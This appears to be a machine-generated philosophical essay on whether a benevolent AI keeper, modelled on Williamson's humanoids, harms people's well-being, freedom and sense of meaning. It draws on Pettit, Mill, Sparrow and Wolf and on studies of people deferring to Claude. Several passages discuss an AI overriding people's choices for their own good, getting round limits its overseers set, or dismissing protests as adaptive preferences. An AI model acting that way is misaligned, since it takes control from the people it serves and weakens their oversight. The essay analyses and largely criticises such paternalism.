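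Defenders of the theory reply that autonomy means willingly endorsing what one does, and doesn't require deciding alone. A girl who trusts her mother's choice and gets on with the puzzle is acting autonomously in this sense. This is a good answer to Iyengar and Lepper, but it makes the theory much less useful as an argument against the humanoids. If endorsement is enough, a woman who is glad that machines plan her day has all the autonomy she needs. The questionnaires mostly measure whether people *feel* free and feel that their actions are their own, not whether anyone could stop them. The research is therefore fairly good evidence that feeling controlled is bad for people, but very little evidence about people who live under a keeper and don't feel controlled.

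### Comfort that nobody earned

Some readers of Williamson worry less about people being confined than about their having an easy life. They suspect that people who get everything for nothing break down. Lotteries are a good test of this because they give large sums of unearned money to people chosen at random.

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a big draw and compared large-prize winners with similar players. They had registered their analysis in advance, so they couldn't search for the most interesting result. Winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference lasted more than a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

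The mental-health questions are especially relevant to Underhill. According to *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, from SOFI, the Swedish institute where Lindqvist works, they covered anxiety, concentration and sleep, and whether people felt important and able to solve everyday problems. If free money made people feel useless, winners should have answered these questions more negatively. Their mental health didn't improve nearly as much as their satisfaction, but it didn't collapse. A hedonist would call the benefit of winning modest, while a desire theorist could call it substantial.

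However, winning a lottery is almost the opposite of meeting the humanoids, because money gives people more control over their lives. They can leave a bad job, move house or pay for a second medical opinion. Nor does the money leave them with nothing to do, since earlier research on Swedish winners found that most kept working and cut their earnings only modestly. The lottery study is good evidence that unearned comfort doesn't ruin people who stay in control of it, but it doesn't show what happens when people lose that control.

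Studies of captive animals are a small piece of evidence on the other side. Given a choice between free food and identical food they have to work for, many animals work for some of their food, which biologists call **contrafreeloading**. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage*, a study of grey parrots, lists rats, giraffes, grizzly bears, chimpanzees and crows among the species that do it. One explanation, which *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* discusses, is that animals need to control their surroundings and find success rewarding in itself.

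The rival explanation is that the animals are checking where they could find food if the free supply ran out. Gerbils' behaviour supports this. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* mentions that gerbils prefer the hard-to-reach food when the food is hidden, but take the easy food when they can see both. Some animals, such as cats, prefer free food, as Delgado, Han and Bain (2021) found in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*. So contrafreeloading gives us some reason to doubt that every animal is best off having everything provided. It can't show that animals mind having a keeper, because the keeper provides both the free food and the food they work for.

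### Whether people notice at the time

Most of this research relies on self-reports. If people don't notice when they hand over something important, they will overstate their well-being, and the cheerful mood in Two Rivers when the humanoids arrive will be weak evidence of how well its residents are doing.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found some evidence that people don't notice. The researchers, mainly at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, used AI models to check 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent Claude's wording unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false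 beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average. They suggest that this preference could reflect a robust human desire to defer.

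The ratings differed when the harm seemed to have actually happened. Users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings. Users who had acted against their own values, or adopted judgments that weren't their own, gave ratings far below average. Some who had sent messages that Claude drafted wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". We shouldn't make too much of this contrast, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by the user's regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up.

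The main result is less open to that objection, because the researchers could classify a conversation as risky without evidence of how the user later felt about it. But people rated whole conversations, so someone in distress may have been thanking Claude for its sympathy. We also don't know how the same person would have rated a reply that handed the decision back to her. And all these users had asked for help and could close the window at any time, so they are a poor model for people who can't leave.

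Still, if people usually found it unpleasant to hand over their judgment, the ratings should have shown some trace of it, and they don't. A resident's approval of her keepers is therefore weaker evidence that they are good for her, though it isn't evidence that they are bad for her. Some of the people who let Claude write their messages may have been right to do so.

Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill or act of deference as a loss of power. Someone who can no longer steer by the stars because she has GPS still gets where she wants to go. By that standard, a humanoid that drives the car takes much less power from its passenger than one that decides where she should want to go.

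### Would a beneficent AI leave people in control?

Even if the evidence were much stronger and proved that people need control over their lives, a defender of beneficent AI could reply that a beneficent AI would therefore make sure they had it. Williamson's humanoids don't, because they aim only at safety and contentment. On this view, stories like his are good arguments against maximizing safety or comfort, but not against beneficence.

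This reply is hard to rebut as far as well-being goes. Either captivity is bad for the captive, in which case a beneficent AI won't impose it, or it isn't, in which case readers are wrong to think she is badly off. The reply works for any theory of well-being.

But it works mostly by definition. It guarantees that an AI with the right aim would treat people well, but leaves open whether anyone can build one. Users' ratings of those conversations with Claude suggest that an AI that learned its aim from what people approve of might get it wrong. Sharma and colleagues ran a small test of this using a preference model, a program that scores an assistant's replies during training by how much people would be expected to like them. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking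 over the user's judgment. Picking the replies that the model scored highest made little difference to how often the assistant did this. The prompts weren't typical of real use, and the method of grading replies was noisy. Still, it looks as though training an AI to please people won't by itself make it protect their control.

The reply also supports less human control than it seems to. If control is one good among several, a beneficent AI will sometimes trade it for another. It might well stop everyone from driving to prevent crashes, since most people can live a full life without driving. The AI would leave people as much control as it judged good for them overall.

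If control is good only because people feel better with it, the AI could give them the feeling without the control. Zookeepers do something like this when they hide food in straw or puzzle feeders so that the animals have to work for it. Humanoids could similarly give people houseplants to care for, as Langer and Rodin did with nursing home residents.

Critics of the reply can therefore say that control that a keeper can take away isn't the control people need. In a reformed Two Rivers, Underhill could mend his screen door only as long as the humanoids judged that it was good for him.

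The nursing-home experiments are evidence against this rejoinder, at least if it is about how people feel. The residents in Hamden got their choices from an administrator who could have taken them back, and Schulz's residents controlled their visits only because he let them. If the experiments show that control helps people, they show that it helps even when someone else can take it away. The decline after Schulz's visits ended supports a more modest version of the complaint, that people are vulnerable when somebody else can end what they have come to depend on. A reliable AI would be less likely than a student visitor to leave at the end of term, but it might still withdraw a freedom it had granted, such as the use of screwdrivers.

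Knowing that an AI could take back control might harm people even if it never did so. An employee whose boss can dismiss her at any time may laugh at his jokes and keep her complaints to herself, although he has never threatened her. If Underhill starts to mend his door in whatever way the humanoids seem to like, he has lost some of what made mending it worthwhile. Researchers could test for this effect on well-being by giving two groups of nursing-home residents the same choices, guaranteeing one group those choices for a year, and telling the other that staff will review them every week. If the second group did worse while making the same choices, control that can be withdrawn would be worth less to people than control they can count on.

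A beneficent AI would presumably take that result into account and offer guarantees. But a guarantee that it could cancel for Underhill's own good wouldn't reassure him much. To give him real control, the AI would have to give up the power to take it back and accept some of his mistakes, including a few it could easily have prevented. Parents do this as their children grow up, often before they feel ready. An AI that did the same would no longer be a keeper. It would be less able to bring about people's good in any single case, but it might still do them more good overall.

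If the AI kept that power but never used it, and Underhill never thought about it, it is hard to see how his well-being has suffered, unless having real authority over one's own life is itself good for a person. Some philosophers would say that the power wrongs him even if it doesn't make his life go any worse.

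## Freedom: whether a kind master still wrongs the person kept

The best-known defender of that view is Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher who built it on Roman ideas about slavery. He explained in an interview with Persuasion that, for the Romans, having a master, or *dominus*, made a person unfree, and that they illustrated this with a slave whose master is kind and gentle. Pettit (2026) repeats in *Domination and Subordination* that such a slave is unfree no matter how much latitude the master allows.

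### The kindly master

Suppose a master never gives his slave an order. He lets him marry, travel and work at whatever he likes, and has no plans to change this. Many philosophers equate freedom with what Isaiah Berlin called **negative liberty**, the absence of interference with a person's choices, so they seem to have to call this slave free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out an odd consequence of this view. A slave who studies his master's moods and learns to please him suffers less interference every year, so by this measure he is gradually becoming free. Most people would say that he has improved his life but is as much a slave as ever. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

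Pettit holds instead that people are free to the extent that nobody dominates them. **Domination** is being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the other ever uses it. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes Pettit's 1997 definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the powerful party doesn't have to take account of the other's interests as the other judges them. A kind keeper's interference can therefore still be arbitrary. The humanoids think constantly about Underhill's interests, but they go by their own opinion of what those are, and he can't make them listen to his.

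People can also interfere without dominating. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without twenty-four hours' notice, even if she pleads. Bob interferes when he refuses her a drink tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can have the keys back tomorrow.

### From the master to the machine

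Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, took up a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970, that if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow thinks that would be a disaster even if the computers were devoted to us. His argument, adapted to a beneficent AI, has three premises:

1. An AI able to look after everyone would have the power to interfere in people's choices.
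2. Nobody could check that power.
3. Anyone with an unchecked power to interfere in people's choices dominates them, and so makes them less free.
4. So the AI would make people less free, however well it treated them.

The first premise is hard to deny for anything like the humanoids. But an AI that could only give advice might do people a lot of good without this power, if they followed the advice because it convinced them.

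For the second, Sparrow relies on a common assumption among writers on superintelligence, that a machine much cleverer than us could get round any limit we set. He considers the proposal that an AI should act as an executive, carrying out what people have decided rather than deciding what would be good for them. He sees some merit in this, but points out that citizens can refuse to accept a government's reasons and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overrule a superintelligent executive, so it would follow instructions only for as long as it chose to.

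*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) tests the second premise on a more modest arrangement. A superintelligent system gets a limited mandate, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and the mandate lapses unless people renew it. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job. But people need to know when to use their override. National experts, courts and voters can restrain the European Commission because each understands enough of its work to notice when something is wrong. If no human could follow the system's reasoning, all these checks would weaken together.

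The second premise is therefore more plausible the further an AI's abilities exceed ours. In 2016, as Rost describes, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a secret program that scores offenders' risk of reoffending, but not to let it determine the sentence. That compromise works as long as a judge can still form her own opinion, but it would be a formality if every judge who had disagreed with the program had turned out to be wrong.

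### Whether only the probability of interference matters

Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, who defend negative liberty, reject the third premise. They think a master's power reduces his slave's freedom only by making interference likely. Carter points out that freedom depends on which actions a person can combine. A slave may be able to insult his master or go to market, but not to insult him and then go to market. If we subtract every combination the master would probably prevent, most slaves with fairly kind masters turn out to be quite unfree, and we don't need a new definition of freedom to explain why.

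Kramer's own example is a gentle giant who is much stronger and cleverer than his neighbours and could easily rule them, but hates the idea and goes to live alone in a cave. Kramer denies that the giant's existence makes anyone unfree, because the chance that he will interfere is negligible. A beneficent AI that left people alone would resemble the giant. The humanoids wouldn't, because they interfere constantly, so Kramer and Carter can condemn Two Rivers as readily as Pettit does.

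Republicans, as Pettit and his allies call themselves, reply that a man with a very kind master still has a master. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they want to reduce the master's power rather than improve his character. This reply doesn't resolve the disagreement.

Our reactions to kind slaveholders may not settle the question either, because we know what happened to their slaves. In *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Tom's first owner is kind but sells him to pay a debt. His second promises to free him but dies first, and the widow sends Tom to auction, where a brutal man buys him. A reader who thinks a kind master's slave is unfree may be responding to this danger, which Kramer and Carter count as a loss of freedom. To test Pettit's view, we would need to imagine a master who can't die, go bankrupt or change his mind, and many people would then be less confident that his slave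 is unfree. A machine might come closer to this than any human master could, though the company that owned it could still sell it.

Some of the intuition survives the test. If two people each run a 1% risk of losing their savings this year, one to a burglar and the other to a master who is entitled to take them, only the burglar's victim can call the police and sue. The slave can only hope that the master leaves his savings alone, so he has a complaint that the other person lacks, even though the probabilities are the same.

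This may not be a complaint about freedom. Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 challenge Pettit's new paper takes up, thinks people in such cases object to being set beneath another person. Another critic, Thomas Simpson, argued in 2017 that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet, because enough of your neighbours could always gang up on you. Republicans can answer that a crowd has no such power until it organizes, but that wouldn't excuse a machine keeper, which is already organized.

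A contributor to *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* makes a political argument in the same spirit as Kramer and Carter's. We bind governments with rules mostly because we can't fully trust them, and fixed rules sometimes give results that everyone regrets. The case for letting a benevolent, superintelligent ruler do whatever is best each time would be good if people could be sure of its benevolence. If they have only its word and a good record so far, they still need the rules.

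### Whether a machine can be a master

The humanoids follow a directive that they advertise to every customer and can't stop following, so they don't act on whims. Whether their power is arbitrary depends on which of two accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy we accept. On the procedural account, power isn't arbitrary if effective rules that everyone knows reliably control it. The humanoids may do rather well by this standard, although their directive is vague enough to leave them a lot of discretion. On the democratic account, the people affected must control the power themselves, and the humanoids fail completely because nobody in Two Rivers can change the directive, not even Sledge, who wrote it.

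The democratic account fits readers' reactions better, since publishing the rule against razors doesn't make it any more bearable. But people also mind interference itself. Most of us wouldn't want to live in a town whose laws regulated every detail of our lives, even if we had an equal vote on them.

Some people hope to build an AI that would never want to act against us. Sparrow replies that people would be free only if the AI *could not* act against them, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to, and he wonders whether such a machine would be an agent at all. This doubt seems weaker than the rest of his reply, since plenty of people could never bring themselves to torture a child and are still agents. He worries more convincingly that if engineers fix a machine's motives forever, they also make any mistake in those motives permanent, which is more or less what Sledge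 did.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, as summarized in Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025), are more optimistic. They argue that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will, and that they leave less to the discretion of officials, who may be hungry, proud or in a bad mood. A loan applicant might well prefer a formula to a clerk who dislikes her accent. But Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens must have equal influence over the people who run the algorithm and be able to challenge its decisions. Otherwise it may transmit the will of its makers. Hamilton thinks this condition already fails for social media and advertising, where users have little power over the companies whose algorithms influence them.

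It is harder to believe that the humanoids have no will, because they plan, argue, and outwit a conspiracy. If they do lack one, we should ask who set their aims and who can change them. If the answer is nobody, living under them is more like living with drought, which can ruin a farmer's life without dominating him.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines domination differently, as reducing a person to an instrument for someone else's ends, without regard for her as the subject of her own life. An AI that cared only about her good wouldn't be using her as an instrument, but it might still show little regard for her as the subject of her own life if it planned that life without ever asking what she thought.

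### Being less free and being wronged

Parents have a great deal of unchecked power over small children, and few people think this wrongs the children. Critics have used this case to argue that non-domination isn't always good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues in reply that a relationship can be valuable as a whole and still have a bad part. Laws that gave children rights against their parents improved family life by reducing the parents' arbitrary power. Families couldn't exist without some of that power, but it is still bad, and we accept it for the sake of what is good in family life.

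Showing that a beneficent AI would dominate people therefore doesn't settle whether they should refuse it. Sparrow grants that we could, in some circumstances, be right to agree to be an AI's pets. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2025), a reply to Sparrow, suggests that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. The comparison with God is useful because people evidently disagree about perfect masters even when they agree on the description. Believers think that God can interfere in anything and that nobody can stop him, yet most of them don't feel wronged. Some atheists find the idea appalling, and Christopher Hitchens compared heaven to North Korea.

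A keeper seems to wrong people when it holds on to power it could share without making them much worse off. Parents can share little power with a two-year-old but much more with a twenty-year-old, and the humanoids could share theirs too. If a machine isn't the kind of thing that can do wrong, the complaint is against whoever put it in charge without asking the people it keeps.

Many readers would gladly live in Banks's Culture, which is a problem for the view that readers recoil from dystopias because they detect domination. The Culture's citizens may leave, but the Minds could stop them, so the Minds are about as pure a case of kind masters as fiction contains. Perhaps these readers don't notice the domination, or perhaps Banks has made them surer of the Minds' goodness than they could be of a real machine's. If neither is true, readers seem to object mostly to a keeper that uses its power.

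### Mill on doing people good against their will

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill objected to the use of power. He held that we may force an adult to do something to protect other people, but never just for her own good. If someone starts across an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall in the river. If the fall is only a risk and he knows about it, he may cross. A machine that thinks quickly would nearly always have time to give the warning.

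One of Mill's reasons is that people generally know their own circumstances and feelings far better than anyone else, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. This was a good argument against Victorian officials, but it is weaker against an AI that has read a woman's letters, followed her sleep and spending for ten years, and compared her with a million people like her. Such an AI might know better than she does which of two jobs would suit her. It wouldn't know everything, because whether a job suits her depends partly on how firmly she commits to it, which she may not have decided yet.

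In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines a self-driving car with orders to prevent harm that refuses to take a man to his best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. The car is surely right about the roads. A cleverer car might also correctly predict how much he would enjoy the party, and even that he'll be glad he stayed home. As the car improves, the man can rely less on Mill's argument from knowledge to object.

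Mill's other reason is that choosing has value in itself. People develop judgment, foresight and self-control by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them, and someone who lets others plan her life needs only an ape's talent for imitation. Mill thought that a person's own way of arranging her life is best because it is hers, even if someone else could design one that is better in itself. He also imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn and even say prayers, and thought that exchanging ordinary people for them would be a considerable loss. He added, in a passage that Krook quotes, that human nature is a tree that has to grow from its own inward forces.

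More information doesn't weaken this reason. A coach who knows everything about her client's body still can't do his press-ups for him. But the value of choosing can be outweighed, and it matters more in some decisions than in others. Letting a machine time a car's brakes, for example, does little harm to anyone's character.

The same division appears in theories of political authority. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. A very capable AI would seem to qualify in many areas, although, as Rost notes, people must be able to judge its record independently, and it might be able to influence the measures they use. Raz also excluded matters on which it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well, which would include choosing a husband but not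 choosing an antibiotic. David Estlund calls the assumption that knowing better gives someone the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy".

Mill didn't apply his principle to children or to what he called backward societies, where he thought despotism was legitimate if it aimed at improving people. This exception bore on his own work, since he spent his career at the East India Company. A superintelligence that saw all of us as we see toddlers could claim the same exception. But Mill's test was whether people can improve through free and equal discussion. Most adults can, and they would still be able to if a more intelligent being arrived.

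AI developers' published rules for their systems are mostly consistent with Mill. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) tells it to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and to lean toward their autonomy when a legal activity endangers only themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its assistant to mention briefly when a request seems to conflict with a user's long-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision. Neither document does much to answer Pettit's objection, because users can't amend either one.

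### What a captive's contentment can show

Most people in Two Rivers might say that how they live is none of Mill's or Pettit's concern. But their contentment may be an adaptive preference, like that of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster, who developed the idea in the 1980s, thought that people adjust their wants to their limited options without knowing it. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. As a partial test, he suggested that if someone wants to stay where she is and is really free to leave, necessity can't have shaped her wish.

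The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to argue against measuring people's welfare by how satisfied they are. He cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and had apparently never felt angry about it until they learned from a government programme what they were entitled to.

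A keeper who raises people can make them content much more reliably than poverty does. Suppose 98% of residents would say they were content if their lives were good, and 95% would if their lives were bad. If a resident said she was content, the probability that her life is good would rise only from 50% to about 51%. A complaint would be more informative, raising the probability that her life is bad from 50% to about 71%.

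Krook imagines an AI that really does act in our interests and makes better decisions than we do, so we hand over more and more of our lives to it and end up as "happy slaves". The phrase recalls American defenders of slavery such as George Fitzhugh, who claimed that the slaves of the South were the happiest people in the world. White visitors reported hearing them sing in the fields, but Douglass answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

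Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. This goes too far, and it concedes to Fitzhugh that happiness is the right test. If slavery were wrong only because it made people miserable, Fitzhugh would have been mistaken only about the facts. Pettit can say that slavery would have been wrong even if every word about the singing had been true. Krook also claims that no reward can compensate for a loss of autonomy. This is plausible only for a near-total loss, since people who join an army or a convent give up much of their autonomy and often think the exchange fair.

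The idea of adaptive preferences is dangerous because anyone who wants to overrule people can use it to blame their objections, or their satisfaction, on a bad upbringing. Berlin gave a related warning that forcing a man to do something for his own good is different from telling him that nobody is forcing him because his real self has agreed. The philosopher Uma Narayan objected to Western descriptions of veiled women as dupes of their culture. The women she wrote about, in a Sufi community in Old Delhi, knew what they disliked about the veil and what they gained by wearing it.

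A keeper could also use the argument against its critics. No human being has ever had a perfectly reliable protector, so perhaps people learned to despise being looked after because they couldn't have it. On this theory, readers who recoil from Two Rivers are like the fox who called the grapes sour because he couldn't reach them. The theory isn't absurd, and a machine that believed it might feel justified in ignoring every protest.

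The safest use of the idea is to doubt a person's testimony without replacing it with someone else's verdict. In Nussbaum's example, the programme gave the women information, and they formed their own demands. If we suspect that a resident of Two Rivers is content only because she knows nothing else, we have a reason to show her other ways of living and let her leave, but not to force her to leave.

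### Consent, exit and contestation

Removing the worst features of Two Rivers one at a time suggested earlier that a keeper's power can disturb readers even when the keeper hardly uses it. We can separate the sources of that power more carefully by comparing versions of one household. In every version, a machine manages Ruth's money, meals, medicine and front door. It is kind and usually right, it has never lied to her or operated on her, and she is content. The versions differ in whether she agreed to the arrangement, whether she can leave, and whether she can get the machine's decisions overturned.

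| Version | Agreed | Can leave | Can contest | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine takes over one morning | No | No | No | Pettit, Mill, and Kramer and Carter |
| Ruth signs a contract for life | Yes | No | No | Pettit and Mill; Kramer and Carter call her less free |
| Ruth signs and can cancel | Yes | Yes | No | Pettit, if she has nowhere else to go |
| Her town votes to install it, and she can vote and appeal | No | No | Yes | Mill, and Kramer and Carter for whatever it prevents |
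| The machine could take over but never does | No | No | No | Pettit |
| Ruth signs, can cancel and can appeal | Yes | Yes | Yes | None of them |

A hedonist objects to none of these, because Ruth is happy in all of them.

The contract for life most resembles what Underhill's neighbours sign. Mill refused to let people sell themselves into slavery because someone who does so uses her freedom to abolish it. Pettit also denies that consent is enough, since a person can agree to let someone dominate her. Andrea's agreement with Bob is different because it ends a day after she stops wanting it. Anyone who thinks a sane adult may bind herself as she pleases will disagree with both philosophers, and has a point if Ruth is eighty and dreads having to decide again.

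Mill and Pettit disagree about whether the town's vote can justify the machine's interference. Suppose the machine hides Ruth's cigarettes because a majority wants everyone to stop smoking. Ruth had a vote, and she can appeal to a panel of neighbours, which sometimes lets people have their cigarettes back. Pettit can accept this interference, as he accepts most laws, if she has an equal share in controlling it. Mill can't, because he feared interference by majorities as much as by kings. They also disagree about a machine that could take over but never does. Mill has no objection if it leaves Ruth alone, but Pettit still thinks she lives at its mercy.

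Being able to leave protects Ruth even without an appeal, because a keeper who wants to keep helping her has to make her willing to stay. It also makes her contentment better evidence, by Elster's test. But she could lose the ability to leave even if no one stops her, since after twenty years she may not remember how to cook or pay a bill. Krook collects research on how people lose skills that machines take over, including a Microsoft survey of 319 office workers in which those who had more confidence in an AI tool reported thinking less critically when they used it. The survey can't establish causation, but if dependence does weaken judgment, Ruth will find it harder both to leave and to contest her keeper's decisions.

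From 2008 to 2021, a court kept the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship. Her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule because she supposedly couldn't manage them, though she was well enough to tour the world. Krook offers her case as an analogy for life under an AI that makes all our decisions in our interest. The analogy is imperfect because she said she had to keep a contraceptive device against her will, which is not kind treatment. Her case is better evidence that a right to appeal can take years to have any effect. She had the right to contest the conservatorship, and a judge oversaw it throughout, but it ended only after fans had protested in public and she had told the court that she wanted her life back.

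She could at least explain herself to a judge who could understand both sides. If Ruth appeals to her neighbours against a machine far more capable than they are, they may have to take its word that the cigarettes would kill her. Ruth could ask another AI to argue for her, as people who don't know the law hire lawyers, and Rost allows that several systems with different aims might check one another. Her freedom would then depend on whether that AI was really working for her and whether she could dismiss it if it wasn't.

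## Meaning: whether a life with nothing left to do is empty

In the last version of her household, Ruth is happy, and she can cancel the contract or appeal the machine's decisions. A reader who still finds something wrong with her life probably minds that nobody needs her to do anything. The machine cooks better than she does, and if she decided to repaint the kitchen, it could do the job much faster than she could.

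Nobody seems to have asked readers whether they still recoil at this point, and it would be useful to know how many do. But one well-known writer recoiled from a real town that was safe, pleasant and easy to leave.

### A week at Chautauqua

In the 1890s the American philosopher and psychologist William James visited the Assembly Grounds on Chautauqua Lake, a summer settlement in New York State devoted to religion and adult education. He described it in "What Makes a Life Significant", the last talk in his *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (1899). The place had a college, model schools, a chorus of seven hundred, every kind of sport and daily lectures by distinguished men. It had no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. James went for a day out of curiosity and stayed for a week, charmed by everything.

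Then he left, and caught himself saying "Ouf! what a relief!" He wanted something savage to restore the balance, even something as bad as an Armenian massacre. He found the town's order too tame, its culture second-rate and its goodness uninspiring, and he complained of the "atrocious harmlessness of all things". He decided that Chautauqua lacked danger and struggle, because the good side had already won there and people were just enjoying the results.

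James's reaction to Chautauqua is testimony that no story can supply, because no author had arranged the town to make him uncomfortable and it had no frightened hero to sympathize with. A writer's need for conflict therefore can't directly explain his reaction. It may have influenced him indirectly, since he also complained that the town was a drama without a villain, as a theatre critic might.

James was only visiting Chautauqua, though, and he enjoyed the visit while it lasted. Most of the others were on holiday too, so their experience didn't show what a lifetime there would be like. Part of his complaint was about taste, as Huxley's was, since he thought ice-cream soda a poor climax to civilization. He also missed danger rather than a sense of being needed, since a lecturer was presumably about as necessary at Chautauqua as at Harvard.

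James soon turned against his own reaction. From the train to Buffalo he saw a workman high on an iron frame, and realized that he had been looking at life as a "remote spectator". He had wanted the heroism of old romances and overlooked the courage of people who build bridges and run freight trains. For a while he admired manual labour above everything else. Then he decided that hard work isn't enough either, because it can be barren for someone who does it only for a bed and a glass of beer. He concluded that a life is significant when a person pursues a fresh ideal with courage and endurance. He thought this could happen anywhere, and was sure that even the people at Chautauqua had some inner struggle he hadn't seen.

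James, the best first-hand witness against a safe and comfortable life, came to think that his recoil had told him little about the people living it, so his experience looks more like a false alarm than a discovery. But his formula still requires effort, and he was thinking about gradual social progress, which would leave people plenty to struggle with. Near the end he quotes the English judge James Fitzjames Stephen, who predicted that people might one day pass through life like passengers crossing the Atlantic in a ship too big for them to feel the waves, and would know much less about the ocean than those who had crossed it in small boats. James admired the passage, though it fits badly with his view that outward conditions hardly matter.

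### Wolf on what makes a life meaningful

*Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (Wolf, 2007) gives a more exact account of what an easy life might lack. Susan Wolf, an American philosopher, thinks meaning is a separate good from happiness and morality. In one of her examples, she stays up all night sewing a butterfly costume for her daughter. She would be better off asleep, and she has no duty to get the angle of the wings right. She does it out of love, and she thinks acting on reasons like this is a large part of what gives a life meaning.

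In her formula, meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person has to care about something worth caring about and engage with it actively, for example by making, protecting or honouring it. Someone who loves smoking cannabis all day cares about something that isn't worth caring about, while an assembly-line worker may make valuable things all day without caring about them.

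Wolf tests this on a case from the philosopher Richard Taylor. The gods have condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, but then take pity and inject him with a drug that makes him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would turn an awful life into a very good one. Wolf argues that the drug makes Sisyphus worse off in at least one way. Either it makes him see something in the stone that isn't there, or it has dulled his mind too much for him to notice how pointless the task is. Readers who pity Sledge after his operation seem to be making the same judgment.

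Life in the original Two Rivers does badly by Wolf's standard, because the humanoids forbid nearly everything people could do about the things they love. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout on Wolf's work lists several types of meaningless life, including the Bankrupt, who devotes himself to a company whose product a new technology makes obsolete, and the Blob, who spends day after day in front of the television in "hazy passivity". Underhill starts the story as the Bankrupt and ends it as something like the Blob.

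The reformed Two Rivers does much better, because Wolf never says that anyone has to *need* what a person does. She counts philosophy and basketball among the things whose value doesn't depend on one's own interest in them, and nobody needs another game of basketball. She also imagines that Sisyphus's stone happens to scare off vultures that would attack a nearby town, and thinks this adds no meaning to his life if he doesn't care about the town. So on her account, being useful isn't enough for meaning, and it doesn't seem to be necessary either. Ruth's life would count as meaningful if she played the cello, grew roses and looked after her friendships.

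The butterfly costume is a harder case. A humanoid could sew better wings in a minute, so a mother who only wants her daughter to have the best possible wings has no reason to stay up sewing. She still has a reason if she wants to give her daughter wings she made herself. Most parents probably want both, and would lose one of their two reasons for staying up.

Wolf's line between worthy and worthless activities is also unclear. She puts crosswords on one side and basketball on the other without giving much of a reason, though plenty of people would reverse them. The ambiguity would matter a great deal in a world where people had little to do except play.

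### What Bostrom thinks would be left

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines that people build superintelligent machines safely and use them well, and asks what human life would then be for. He calls this condition "post-instrumental" because nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

In his review *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom separates two problems. One is **shallow redundancy**, in which machines do all the paid work. Bostrom considers this fairly manageable, as long as people develop a culture that teaches them to use leisure well. *Book review*, on LessWrong, mentions his examples of children and retired people, who mostly don't have jobs and whom nobody regards as failures.

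Under **deep redundancy**, unpaid effort loses its practical point as well. Tiny robots could exercise people's muscles while they sleep, and machines could edit new knowledge into their brains, so going for a run or studying French would be a slow way to get something available at once. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* adds the example of parenting. If an AI nanny would raise a child better, parents who insist on doing it themselves are making the child worse off.

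In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom says that practical needs, such as having to pay the rent and brush our teeth, give our lives a shape, much as an exoskeleton holds an insect's soft parts together. Without such needs, he says, we might turn into "contented pleasure blobs". He then imagines adding one good thing after another to such a life to see whether it would be worth wanting.

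He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly and might value more if they could try what advanced technology would offer. They might, but people also change their minds about heroin after trying it. He then adds "experience texture", so that people take pleasure in beauty, truth or goodness instead of just feeling good. This makes the life more attractive, but Wolf would say it is still too passive to be meaningful, because people could recognize that something is valuable without doing anything about it.

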